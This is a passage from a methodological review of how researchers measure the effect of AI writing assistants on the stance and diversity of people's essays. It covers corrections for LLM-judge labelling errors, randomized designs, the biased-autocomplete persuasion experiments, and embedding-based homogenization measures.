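Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2026) state in *Predictions as Surrogates* that this correction assumes the coded and uncoded texts come from the same distribution. Unassisted essays do not represent assisted ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues cover certain cases in which the two sets differ, but reweighting unassisted essays to match assisted ones in length or topic wouldn't show how the judge scores prose missing from the coded sample.

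With labels from both groups, the team can also work out the average human score for each of the judge's labels within each group. Ji and colleagues call this recalibration. In the invented study, these averages are as follows.

| Judge's label | Written alone | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| For | +0.95 | +0.85 |
| Neutral | +0.03 | −0.08 |
| Against | −0.89 | −1.00 |

The team replaces the judge's scores with these averages and then corrects as before. It splits the coded essays into parts and recalibrates each part using the others, so that the averages are not fitted to the same essays that supply the correction. Recalibration helps very little here, reducing the gap variance for assisted essays from 0.090 to 0.087. It should help more when a model's labels are further from the human ones, for example because its training data differed from the texts under study.

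Any further comparison needs enough coded essays of its own. If a quarter of the writers are under 30, each group has 500 essays by these writers, about 75 of them coded. The interval around their shift would be about ±0.14, too wide to detect a shift of 0.08.

### Coding some texts more often than others

The coders' time is best spent where the judge is likely to be wrong. Design-based supervised learning, the method in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), allows for this. The team gives each essay a known probability π of being coded, which may differ between essays but is never zero. It then calculates a corrected score for every essay:

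$$\tilde{y}_i = g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(y_i - g_i)$$

*R* is 1 if people coded the essay and 0 if not, and *g* is the human score predicted from the judge's label and anything else the team knows about the essay. In the simplest case, *g* is the judge's score.

Suppose the judge scores an essay +1, the coders score it 0, and π is 0.15. The corrected score is 1 + (0 − 1)/0.15, or −5.67. The judge's error is weighted by 1/0.15, or 6.67, because the coded essay also represents uncoded ones. An uncoded essay with the same judge score keeps its +1. A score of −5.67 makes no sense for a single essay, and these scores are meaningful only when averaged, so the team can't use individual scores to tell which writers moved.

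Each essay's probability of being selected for human coding matters when the team oversamples doubtful essays. For example, the judge's label might change between repeated runs for 500 of the 2,000 assisted essays, and the team might code many more of these than of the 1,500 with stable labels.

| Assisted essays | Unstable label | Stable label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
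| Coded | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Probability of selection | 2/5 | 1/15 | |
| Mistakes found, all +1 | 68 | 2 | 70 |
| Mistakes divided by probability | 170 | 30 | 200 |

Without weights, the mean error appears to be 70/300, or 0.23. Subtracting 0.23 would cut the assisted mean to 0.07 and turn the shift into −0.05. Weighting gives the correct mean error of 200/2,000, or 0.10. Because of the extra effort on unstable essays, these 300 labels also measure the judge's mean error as precisely as about 500 from an even draw would.

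### Using the judge's confidence to choose texts

*Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024) automates this choice with a method called confidence-driven inference. The method prompts an LLM for a label and then for the probability that the label is right. People code a first batch of texts, and a second model learns from that batch how the size of the LLM's errors depends on its stated confidence. Later batches favour texts with larger expected errors. The final estimate weights each coded text according to its probability of selection and gives the LLM's labels a weight λ, as in *PPI++*.

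The researchers tested this on texts that people had already labelled, so they knew the answer from full human coding. They measured the gain in effective sample size, meaning how many more human labels it would take to reach the same precision without the model. The table gives results for 500 human-coded texts and labels from GPT-4o. The last column shows how often 90% intervals based only on the model's labels contained the answer from full human coding.

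| Quantity estimated | Gain, even draw | Gain, confidence-driven | Coverage, model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | −17% | 30% | 52% |
| Effect of "we" and "us" on politeness | −8% | 319% | 69% |
| Wording and stance on global warming | 14% | 103% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning news articles | 21% | 30% | 2% |
| Share of right-leaning news articles | 61% | 64% | 90% |

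To match the precision of 1,000 human labels, the method needed about 250 to 750, depending on the task. The claim that it saves at least 25% is based on this range. However, the table doesn't isolate the benefit of using confidence, because the model always had full weight in the even draw, while its weight, λ, was chosen from the data in the confidence-driven version. Some of the advantage probably came from choosing λ, especially on the two politeness tasks, where giving the model full weight did worse than ignoring it.

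The global-warming task is the closest to a study of assisted writing. It tested whether headlines containing words such as "expert" or "proven" were more likely to agree that global warming is a serious concern. They were less likely to agree according to the human labels, but more likely according to GPT-4o's. This happened even though GPT-4o's labels matched the human labels better here, with a kappa of 0.57, than in the politeness or news tasks.

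The judge's confidence was a useful guide to its accuracy in all three collections, but Gligorić and colleagues warn that badly chosen sampling probabilities can be worse than giving every text an equal chance of selection. If a judge were confidently wrong about polished essays, for instance, the team would rarely code them, and each mistake it did find would get a very large weight. Giving every essay at least a 5% chance of selection limits any weight to 20.

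### Stopping when the interval is narrow enough

A team may want to code in batches and stop once the result is clear. But if it checks an ordinary 95% interval after every batch and stops the first time the interval excludes zero, it will find a false shift more than 5% of the time.

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) address the problem in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* with a method that produces a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true mean. A researcher can therefore stop collecting labels at any point. The method starts by sending texts to people at a constant rate. Once it has at least 30 human labels, it favours texts whose human label is hardest to predict from the scores of several LLM judges, but every text keeps a minimum chance of selection.

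On Chatbot Arena, a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to produce an interval 0.10 wide, 21% fewer than the roughly 1,100 needed by the strongest competing method. Gao and colleagues also applied the method to the political leaning of news articles.

The method estimates one mean at a time, so the minimum-wage team could run it separately on each group with 97.5% intervals and combine the two intervals into a cautious 95% interval for the shift. Fixing the number of coded essays in advance is simpler and probably good enough for a collection of 4,000.

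### Which correction to use

In *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) compared prediction-powered inference with design-based supervised learning. They used four datasets, including product reviews and offensive German tweets, and labels from four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For each dataset, they estimated how several text features related to a yes/no label, then measured how far each method's estimate was from the estimate obtained using all the human labels.

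Design-based supervised learning and prediction-powered inference both did better on average than a small set of human labels alone. Design-based supervised learning had the smaller errors overall, but on a misinformation dataset it did worse than prediction-powered inference and the human labels at every sample size. The researchers ruled out several explanations but couldn't find the cause.

They also found both methods unstable with fewer than 200 human labels. Their analyses estimated five numbers at once, so estimating a difference between two means may take fewer labels. Even so, 100 coded essays per group is close to the minimum. If the team draws essays evenly within each group and uses the judge's score as the prediction, the two methods give nearly the same answer.

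Corrected estimates can be imprecise when the classifier or LLM judge is inaccurate. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Noisy Text and Image Annotations* (Nakamura, 2025) re-examined a study of more than 200,000 immigration speeches in the US Congress. A trained classifier had labelled the speeches' tone with about 65% accuracy, and people had coded 3,643 segments. Using the classifier's labels directly exaggerated the difference in tone between the parties. Correcting for the classifier's errors raised the standard error of that difference from 0.003 to 0.020. The original standard error was too small because it left out the uncertainty about those errors.

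Nakamura proposes a neural network that learns which features of a text explain the human labels. The method assumes coders see only the text, not other information such as the speaker's party. In the congressional data, it cut the standard error of the corrected estimate by about a third. In simulations, it beat the existing corrections except when the classifier was more than 90% accurate, so it would add little to the minimum-wage study.

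### When the human labels are wrong

All these corrections move the estimate towards the coders' labels, including the coders' mistakes. Suppose polished prose leads the coders of the minimum-wage essays to score assisted essays 0.05 too high. The gap they find for the assisted group is then −0.05 instead of −0.10, and the corrected shift is 0.13 instead of 0.08. The interval doesn't account for this error, because it reflects only the chance involved in drawing the samples.

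In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) simulated collections of 50,000 texts in which a classifier labelled everything, two fallible coders labelled a tenth, and an expert reviewed some of that tenth. The true relationship between a feature of the texts and the label was 1. Design-based supervised learning with the coders' majority label underestimated this relationship by at least 0.41, and its 95% intervals never contained the true value. A majority vote didn't help because the coders tended to make mistakes on the same difficult texts.

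The same labels gave an overall share of positive texts within one percentage point of the correct figure, because the coders' mistakes in each direction almost balanced across the collection. Those mistakes still weakened the estimated relationship. A shift between two groups is also a relationship, so the minimum-wage team can't assume that coders who get the overall average right will also get the shift right.

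Chew and Williams use the expert's rulings on a random part of the coded texts to correct the coders' labels, then use the corrected labels to correct the classifier's. This two-step method removed nearly all the bias. Compared with using only the expert-reviewed texts, it reduced the typical error by 17% when the coders and classifier were good and by 10% under more realistic conditions. With poor coders and few expert reviews, it made almost no difference. In a test on about 116,000 Wikipedia comments, correcting with the majority label missed the target of −1.42 by 0.33, and the two-step method missed it by 0.01. The target came from a separate panel of crowd workers, so the test doesn't show that the method recovers an objective truth.

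The expert must also review some texts on which the coders agree. The minimum-wage team's third coder settles only disagreements, so mistakes shared by the first two go undetected. If the two coders agree on 480 of the 600 essays, the team could send a random 48 of those to the third coder. If the third coder overturned 3, that would suggest about 30 shared mistakes among the 480. Chew and Williams's method handles only yes/no labels, so the team would estimate the share of essays *for* and the share *against* separately, then subtract the second from the first.

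The result still includes the expert's bias. Nakamura's method uses several imperfect human labels without an expert, but it assumes that coders' mistakes don't depend on the text's content or its correct label. Coders who mistake polished writing for support would break that assumption, and they are the ones most likely to create a false shift.

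## Comparing people who write with and without an assistant

With a corrected estimate, the minimum-wage team knows how far the assisted essays differ from the unassisted ones, but not yet whether the assistant caused the difference, because different people wrote the two sets. Someone who asks an assistant for help with a political essay may be busier, younger or less sure of their opinion than someone who doesn't.

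### Designing the comparison

Random assignment solves this problem. If a coin toss decides who gets the assistant, the two groups should start with the same mix of views, apart from chance differences. The control group also has to write without AI. Abdulhai and colleagues told their controls that they would check the essays for AI-generated text and refuse to pay anyone who had used it. If a fifth of the minimum-wage controls secretly used a similar assistant, the study would measure the real shift of 0.08 as only about 0.064.

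Asking people for their views before they write makes the estimated difference between the two groups more precise. Essay scores vary largely because writers disagree, and adjusting for earlier views removes the part of that variation they predict. If earlier views correlate with essay scores at ρ, a share 1 − ρ² of the variance remains. With a correlation of 0.6, 64% remains, and precision improves as much as it would from recruiting 56% more writers.

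People who have just declared a position may feel bound to defend it in the essay. Jakesch and colleagues therefore waited until the end of their experiment to ask participants what they had believed before writing. But the assistants had already shifted those answers by 14% of a standard deviation, so adjusting for them would remove some of the effect along with the noise. Asking several weeks before the experiment reduces both problems.

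The team should also log which suggestions each writer saw and accepted, and survey the writers as well as scoring their text. Logs help explain how the text changed, and a survey can detect whether the writer's opinion changed with it.

### An assistant with an opinion

Later work builds mainly on an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. They asked 1,506 Americans to reply, on a mock discussion site, to a post about whether social media is good for society. They randomly assigned people to write alone (507), with an assistant that suggested text in favor of social media (508), or with one that suggested text against it (491). Both assistants ran on GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. When a writer paused, the assistant displayed a suggested continuation in grey, which the writer could accept word by word.

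The researchers set the opinion the model would express with a hidden instruction placed before the writer's text. When writers argued strongly for the other side, the model's suggestions drifted towards their views, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Crowd workers later judged that 86% of the complete sentences the model suggested supported the intended side, compared with 62% when the model finished a sentence the writer had started.

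A separate group of 500 people labelled the 9,223 sentences in the posts. When two of them labelled the same sentence, they agreed 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76. Many sentences may have had only one label, so the kappa may describe only part of the data.

People who wrote alone argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. Jakesch and colleagues report that writers whose assistant favoured social media were 2.04 times as likely to argue that it is good, and writers whose assistant criticised it were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad. These multiples come from a logistic regression, so they are probably odds ratios rather than ratios of percentages. Multiplying the odds by 2.04 would raise the 28% to about 44%, while multiplying the percentage itself would raise it to 57%.

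The researchers also scored each writer's sentences from −1 (bad) to +1 (good) and averaged the scores. Each assistant moved this average by about 0.29 towards its own side, or half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.5).

Testing two assistants that argue opposite sides also helps expose scoring errors. For example, the minimum-wage team could add one assistant prompted to support the rise and one prompted to oppose it. The judge might score all assisted text 0.12 too high because of its style.

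| Invented study | Real shift | Measured shift |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant that supports the rise | +0.20 | +0.32 |
| Assistant that opposes the rise | −0.20 | −0.08 |

The real effect of each assistant's opinion is 0.20, half the distance between the measured shifts. The judge's error is 0.12, the average of the two shifts, although a real effect common to both assistants would change the average in the same way. In the social media experiment, the two shifts were almost equal in size, so the people labelling the sentences probably didn't mistake GPT-3's style for optimism. They could still have mistaken a confident sentence for a one-sided one, whichever side it favoured. That error would exaggerate both shifts, and comparing the two assistants wouldn't remove it.

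### What the logs add

Paid participants did not generally let the assistant write their posts just to finish quickly, though haste may still explain some of the suggestions they accepted. According to the logs, assisted writers wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant. They wrote most of the rest by starting a sentence and accepting the assistant's ending. About a quarter of writers accepted no suggestions, while a tenth let the assistant write more than three quarters of the post.

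Convenience still seems to matter. The assistants moved the average sentence score by 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. People weren't randomly assigned to write quickly or slowly, and some may have finished quickly because they accepted a lot of suggestions. But haste alone can't easily explain the shift among the slower writers.

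Counting the words that writers accept also misses some of the assistant's influence. Bhat and colleagues analysed the same logs and found that the median assisted writer accepted 28 words in a 112-word post. In their interviews, some people described rejecting a suggestion and then writing about the same topic, sometimes to argue against it. Others said they had not planned to mention misinformation or harassment before the assistant suggested it.

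Comparing whole texts from people randomly assigned to write with or without an assistant includes the assistant's influence on the words they write themselves, so the team doesn't have to trace it. If the team instead deleted the words each writer accepted from the assistant and scored the rest as the writer's own view, it would credit the writer with arguments that the assistant prompted.

### The text moves further than the writer

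After the writing task, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants whether social media is good for society. Among participants who had written alone, 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The shift in attitudes was *d* = 0.22 with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. Both are less than half the shift in the text itself, which was 0.5. Treating the posts as a direct record of opinion would therefore have overstated how much the assistants changed participants' views.

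Part of this gap could come from measurement. A single survey question is a noisy measure, and noise shrinks *d*:

$$d_{\text{observed}} = d_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

If attitudes had really moved by 0.5, the question's reliability would have to be as low as about 0.17 to produce the observed 0.2, which would mean the answers were mostly random. Noise may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

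The gap also depends on the units. Survey answers vary more from person to person than averages of several sentences do, so dividing by the standard deviation makes the attitude shift look smaller. If we score the survey answers −1, 0 and +1, we can estimate from the published figures that attitudes shifted by about 0.17, compared with 0.29 for the text. The text then moved 1.7 times as far as the attitudes, instead of 2.4 times. The two scales still don't measure quite the same thing, because the text score averages the arguments in a post, while the survey records an overall verdict.

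The interviews suggest why an assistant would shift people's text more than their opinions. Several people accepted suggestions that they broadly agreed with, or that merely didn't contradict their views, even when they wouldn't have made the point themselves. A writer who does this can produce a one-sided post while still holding a balanced opinion.

The survey may not measure only belief either. Someone who has just written five sentences criticising social media may answer a question about it to stay consistent with them. Jakesch and colleagues put other questions between the writing task and the opinion question to make the purpose less obvious, and only about 14% of participants guessed that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions. But they asked the opinion question in the same session, so the answers are weak evidence of what people believed a month later.

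The minimum-wage team can ask the writers directly about their attitudes. That would be better than estimating the change in attitudes by multiplying the text shift of 0.08 by a standard fraction, because the ratio of attitude change to text shift comes from one topic and two deliberately one-sided assistants.

### Testing attitudes on more topics

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026, in *Science Advances*) extended the work in two experiments with 2,582 people. The table draws on *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), an account of the research.

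| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | 1,485 | 1,097 |
| Topic | Standardised testing in education | Death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking |
| Model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Attitudes measured | After writing | Weeks before writing, and after |
| Extra test | A fixed list of the AI's arguments | Warnings about the AI's bias |

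The assistants again suggested text that favoured a chosen side. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a participant who typed "In my view" and received a suggestion that the death penalty violates the US constitution. In the first experiment, people who wrote with the assistant were nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. In the second, assisted writers moved towards the assistant's side from the views they had given weeks earlier, while the control group didn't move. The control group is valuable because people's answers can change over a few weeks for many reasons.

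The fixed list tests whether the arguments alone are enough to change people's views. People who read the list before writing changed their views less than people who received suggestions as they typed. The researchers conclude that part of the influence comes from getting people to include biased viewpoints in their own writing. That is plausible, but people may also have given the list less attention. In the social media experiment, assisted writers had suggestions on screen for nearly two minutes on average, and participants would probably not study a list for that long.

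Dolan also reports that attitudes shifted among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggested words. If so, a writer's attitudes can shift even when the text doesn't change. However, lead author Sterling Williams-Ceci made a weaker claim to Dolan, that the shift appeared "even including" these people. The average including them could shift by half a point even if none of them changed, as long as the other 70% shifted by about 0.7. And since these people chose to reject every suggestion, comparing them with the whole control group would not be a randomized comparison. The interviews on social media make some influence on them believable, but the published accounts of this result don't establish how large it was.

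The researchers told some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift in attitudes. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. This is an ethical problem for anyone planning such an experiment, because researchers normally rely on a debriefing to undo an experiment's effects on participants.

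These experiments provide better evidence about attitudes than the 2023 one because they covered five more topics and the second experiment recorded people's views in advance. They add less about scoring text. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the suggestions made people's writing more biased, but neither Dolan's account nor the paper's abstract describes how the essays were scored or gives the size of a shift in the text to compare with the half-point change in attitudes. Four of the six authors had also worked on the 2023 experiment, so a replication by an unconnected team would be useful.

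### The rise in neutral essays

Researchers had told all these assistants to argue a side. In the money-and-happiness study, Abdulhai and colleagues came closer to everyday use by letting 55 people use gpt-4o-mini however they liked while 45 others wrote alone. They then divided the 55 by how they had used it. Twenty-eight generated less than 40% of their text with the assistant, including 12 who refused to use it to generate the essay, and the other 27 were heavy users.

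The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than among the controls. This is a relative difference, and the text of the paper doesn't give the two shares. Shares of 10% and 17% would fit, as would 40% and 68%. The reported statistical significance suggests that the shares were closer to the second pair, because the first difference would be far from significant in groups this small.

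The paper gives two p-values for what appears to be the same comparison, 0.017 in a caption and "below 0.036" in the main text. Both are under the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result is significant either way, but it is unclear which test the researchers intended. The test's degrees of freedom also imply 71 essays, one fewer than the combined total of 72 for the 45 controls and 27 heavy users.

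Abdulhai and colleagues report no comparison of gpt-4o's stance labels with human labels in the main text or the appendices. Two people could label 100 short essays in a day or two, and comparing their labels with gpt-4o's would show whether gpt-4o labeled essays neutral more readily when the closely related gpt-4o-mini had helped write them.

A more basic problem is that the heavy users selected themselves. Random assignment made the full group of 55 comparable with the 45 controls, but it didn't do the same for the 27 heavy users within that group. This problem remains even though the researchers checked people's own estimates of their use against their chat logs and set the dividing line for heavy use before analysing the results, so they didn't choose it to suit the finding.

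The questionnaire before the task covered attitudes to AI and confidence in writing, but not opinions about money, so nobody can check whether the heavy users were already more neutral. Supporting the paper's claim that these essays fail to convey people's actual opinions would also require a record of those opinions. Heavy users rated their essays as much less in their own voice than controls did, but were about as satisfied with them. This is evidence that the essays lost style or personality, but a person can find an essay stiff and still agree with its conclusion.

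### Comparing everyone as assigned

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by comparing everyone offered the assistant with everyone who wasn't, whatever they did with it. Medical researchers call this an intention-to-treat analysis. The next table shows two situations with the same figures for controls and heavy users. The counts are invented, but they give a relative rise of 67% and a p-value of about 0.03, close to the published results.

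| Neutral essays (invented counts) | The assistant makes heavy users neutral | Neutral people choose heavy use |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | 18 of 45 (40%) | 18 of 45 (40%) |
| Heavy users | 18 of 27 (67%) | 18 of 27 (67%) |
| Others offered the assistant | 11 of 28 (39%) | 4 of 28 (14%) |
| Everyone offered the assistant | 29 of 55 (53%) | 22 of 55 (40%) |

Comparing heavy users with controls gives the same result in both columns. Comparing people by the group they were assigned to gives a rise of 13 percentage points in the first column and none in the second. In the second column, the assistant changed nobody's essay, but neutral writers chose to use it heavily.

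Abdulhai and colleagues could run this comparison with the labels they already have, but 100 people are too few for a clear answer. The 95% interval for the 13-point rise in the first column is about −7 to 32 points. Reliably detecting a rise of that size would require roughly 240 people in each group.

The comparison as assigned estimates how offering people an assistant affects their writing, whether or not they use it. A school or newspaper deciding whether to provide one would want this estimate. For someone worried about heavy use, the estimate is diluted because half the people offered the assistant hardly let it write.

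There is a standard way to undo the dilution:

$$\text{effect on heavy users} = \frac{\text{difference as assigned}}{\text{share who became heavy users}}$$

In the first column, this is 0.127/0.49, or about 26 percentage points. The formula assumes that offering an assistant affects only the people who then use it heavily. This looks doubtful, because some of the lighter users in the money-and-happiness study asked the assistant for arguments and built their essays around them. If the assistant changed their essays too, the formula would count that change as part of the effect on heavy users.

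A better solution is to assign the type of help at random. The minimum-wage team could give some writers an assistant that only answers questions, others one that only edits a finished draft, and others one that writes a full draft from notes. Röttger and colleagues varied the model's share of the writing in a similar way when they studied readers' impressions. Some people will still ignore the help, but the team can compare writers by the assistant they were assigned and learn which kind of assistance changes the value content of the text.

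Analysing people as assigned also means keeping their essays in the data. When Bhat and colleagues prepared the social media logs for their topic analysis, they dropped incomplete records and sessions with unusual writing or pause times, keeping 91% of the controls but only 83% of the assisted writers. This loss could bias an estimate of the text shift, though it may matter little for a study of how people respond to suggestions. For example, if the rules mostly removed assisted writers who finished very quickly, they would remove the people whose text had shifted most.

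The minimum-wage team can safely exclude careless participants if it does so before anyone learns which group they are in. Jakesch and colleagues used such an attention check before the writing task, and 8% of people failed it. About 6% of those admitted later dropped out. The team should report dropouts separately for each group, because an irritating assistant could drive away the people who disagree with it.

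## Measuring whether assisted writers' views converge

An assistant can make people's views more alike without changing the average. Suppose 40% of the essays in a group support a policy, 20% are neutral and 40% oppose it. With an assistant's help, the shares become 20%, 60% and 20%. If support is scored 1, neutrality 0 and opposition −1, the average is 0 both times. Comparing only averages would show no effect, even though the share of essays that take a side fell from 80% to 40%.

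Two common measures of spread reveal the change. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Entropy is highest when every label is equally common:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here *p*<sub>k</sub> is the share of essays with label *k*. Entropy falls from 1.52 to 1.37 bits. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) takes this measure from ecology, where entropy falls when a few species come to dominate a community.

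A judge that overuses "neutral" would produce the same figures even if views had not changed. If the assisted essays still split 40/20/40, but the judge labelled half of the essays that take a side as neutral, its labels would split 20/60/20. The rise in neutral essays in the money-and-happiness study could be real convergence or this kind of error. If the judge made the same error equally often in both groups, it would not create false convergence, but in this example it would halve the measured fall in variance.

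Scoring errors that distort the average may barely affect the spread. In the minimum-wage study, the judge's scores put the shift in the average at 0.20 when it is really 0.08, but their variance is nearly correct.

| Invented study | Written alone | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: for, neutral, against | 38%, 34%, 28% | 47%, 36%, 17% |
| Human coding: for, neutral, against | 39%, 34%, 27% | 40%, 40%, 20% |
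| Variance from the judge's labels | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Variance from human coding | 0.65 | 0.56 |

The team should use the human-coded sample to correct the share of each label in each group, then calculate the variance and entropy from the corrected shares.

Convergence is a property of a group of essays, so it makes no sense to ask a judge to rate a single essay for it. An essay that weighs both sides can make a group more or less uniform, depending on whether most of the others do the same.

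The mean and the variance are also linked, because the scale is bounded. When the mean is *m*, the variance can't exceed 1 − *m*², so an assistant that pushed nearly everyone to one side would also reduce the variance. Reporting the share of every label in both groups lets readers see which kind of change took place.

### Choosing a measure

Variance and entropy can move in opposite directions. If the middle 20% of the 40/20/40 group split evenly between the two sides, the group would become 50/0/50. Variance would rise from 0.8 to 1 because people would be further apart, but entropy would fall from 1.52 to 1 because only two positions would be left. Variance is better for measuring how divided a group is, while entropy is better for measuring how many positions it includes.

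Entropy also depends on which labels the team merges. In the invented study, merging the four zero-scoring labels into *neutral* gives an entropy of 1.57 bits for essays written alone and 1.52 for assisted essays, so the assisted essays look slightly more alike. If the team drops the unrelated and unclear essays and keeps *argues both sides* separate from *takes no position*, entropy is higher for the assisted essays, at 1.85 bits compared with 1.73. This is because people writing alone rarely argue both sides, so the assisted essays are spread more evenly over the four remaining labels. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) describe a similar problem in research on whether language models agree with one another too much. They found that the apparent excess can virtually disappear depending on the analyst's choices, such as how much agreement to expect. As with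 prompts, the minimum-wage team should choose its labels before comparing the groups.

Stance labels don't record people's reasons. Suppose 40% of each group supports the rise. The supporters who write alone divide evenly between four arguments: rent, dignity, staff turnover and inequality. Among the assisted supporters, 85% argue from rent and 5% use each of the others. Both groups have the same stance labels and the same number of distinct arguments, but the entropy of the arguments is 2 bits without assistance and 0.85 bits with it. A count of distinct arguments also grows with the number of essays, so the team should only compare counts from groups of equal size. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) argue in *Narrowing the Horizon* that an overall diversity score doesn't identify what has been lost, so the team should also list the arguments that became rarer.

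Many researchers avoid labels altogether and average the embedding similarity of every pair of texts in a group:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} \text{sim}(i,j)$$

Comparing texts by their embeddings requires no codebook and works on millions of texts. But embeddings can place a claim close to its denial, so a group split into two opposing camps that use the same words could look very uniform.

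The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of different texts. Researchers put the similarities in a square table, divide every entry by the number of texts, and calculate the table's eigenvalues λ, which sum to 1. The score is

$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

The Vendi score is 1 for ten identical essays and 10 for ten essays with nothing in common. For two essays with a similarity of 0.9, the normalized similarity matrix has eigenvalues of 0.95 and 0.05, which gives a score of 1.22. The score is easier to interpret than an average similarity, but any fault in the embeddings also affects it.

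### How text length distorts embedding similarity

One of those faults can produce a false finding on its own. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) reanalysed an earlier study by Liu of two political forums on Reddit. The earlier study had found that conservatives' comments became more alike after late 2022, while liberals' comments changed much less. Its encoder was a version of DeBERTa that had not been trained to measure similarity, and it gave random pairs of comments an average similarity of 0.92. All its embeddings point in roughly the same direction, and longer comments lie closer to that direction regardless of content. Conservatives' comments had been getting shorter until about 2022, when their length stopped falling. In the similarity scores, this looked like growing diversity that ended just as ChatGPT was released.

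Liu and Shu tested this explanation in three ways.

- They cut 20,000 long comments to different lengths. The average similarity was 0.904 for the first 10 words and 0.968 for the first 150. The rise of 0.064 is eight times the change that the earlier study had reported for conservatives.
- They replaced every comment with a random one of similar length from any group and month. This placebo contained no information about politics or dates, but it reproduced 81% of the gap between conservatives and liberals.
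- They took comments from a single pool and cut them to the lengths found in each group and month, so that every group had the same content. This reproduced 78% of the gap.

Their proposed control is to sort texts into five bands by word count, calculate the average similarity within each band, and weight the five averages equally. With this control, the gap was no longer significant under any of three encoders. Switching to an encoder trained for similarity was not enough by itself. In the cutting test, one such encoder's scores stayed between 0.125 and 0.151, but another's rose from 0.452 to 0.612.

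Randomized experiments are less exposed to this problem than studies of change over time. Liu and Shu rated 31 homogenization studies, and none of the 14 that compared groups at one time with a suitable encoder seemed at risk. But an assistant may make essays longer, so the minimum-wage team should run the placebo and report its results with and without length bands. Banded results aren't enough on their own because, if the assistant changes how much people write, assisted and unassisted essays of equal length may come from different kinds of writers.

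A popular fix for the shared direction can do more harm than the original problem. Researchers subtract the average embedding from every text, then stretch each result back to a length of 1. If two nearly identical essays lie just on either side of the average, subtraction leaves two very short vectors pointing in opposite directions, and stretching them makes the essays look as different as possible. Liu and Shu found this effect in a story-writing experiment by Doshi and Hauser. Writers who had seen one AI-generated idea produced more similar stories, by 0.58 to 1.03 standard deviations depending on the encoder. After subtracting and stretching, their stories seemed *less* similar, by 0.23 to 0.39 standard deviations. Liu and Shu recommend measuring each text's squared distance from its own group's average, without stretching.

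### Wording and ideas

Wording and ideas are easier to separate in computer code than in prose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) analysed 61,565 programs that people published between 2019 and mid-2026 while competing on Kaggle, a site where contestants all work on the same data problem. One measure compared the literal text of the programs, such as variable names. The other used an encoder built to find code that does the same job. To check the two measures, Burtch wrote artificial programs that combined five methods with five naming styles. The text measure grouped the programs by naming style, and the encoder grouped them by method.

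After ChatGPT's release, the text of programs in the same contest grew more alike, and the trend in their average distance turned downward (p = 0.005). The encoder detected no significant change in the programs' approach. The convergence was strongest in variable names and in routine steps such as loading and plotting data, and did not extend to the choice of machine-learning algorithm. Burtch suggests that people specify what they care about and leave the rest to the assistant. If the same holds for essays, someone who tells an assistant to argue for a higher minimum wage would be choosing the stance but leaving the arguments to the assistant.

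The evidence that approaches stayed diverse is weaker than the evidence that wording converged. Burtch's distance measure subtracts the average and stretches, which Liu and Shu warn against. A second measure, effective rank, gave the same pattern without stretching. It resembles the Vendi score but counts the independent directions in which programs differ, so it would stay the same if every program moved halfway towards the group's average. In contests where more of the code comments looked AI-written, approaches were somewhat more alike too (p = 0.028), by about half as much as wording was. Contestants also have a reason to be original that few essay writers share.

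Experiments on essays have found some convergence in ideas. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023), 38 freelance writers wrote 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics, working alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. Both models predate ChatGPT. Another model then summarised each essay as a list of key points, about seven on average.

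| Measure | Alone | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-word sequences that are unique | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| Key points that are unique | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Overlap of key points between essays (0 to 1) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |

The key points in the InstructGPT essays were significantly less diverse than those in the other essays. The text that people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before, so the drop in diversity came from the text the model contributed. Each model supplied about a third of the text in its essays, yet GPT-3 had no significant effect on how similar the essays were, which suggests that an assistant with more varied output reduces diversity less.

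The table's last two rows partly reflect wording, because Padmakumar and He treated two key points as the same if they shared enough words. "Rents are too high" and "people can't afford housing" would have counted as different ideas, so an assistant that made everyone use the first phrase would have seemed to remove an idea even if it had changed only their wording.

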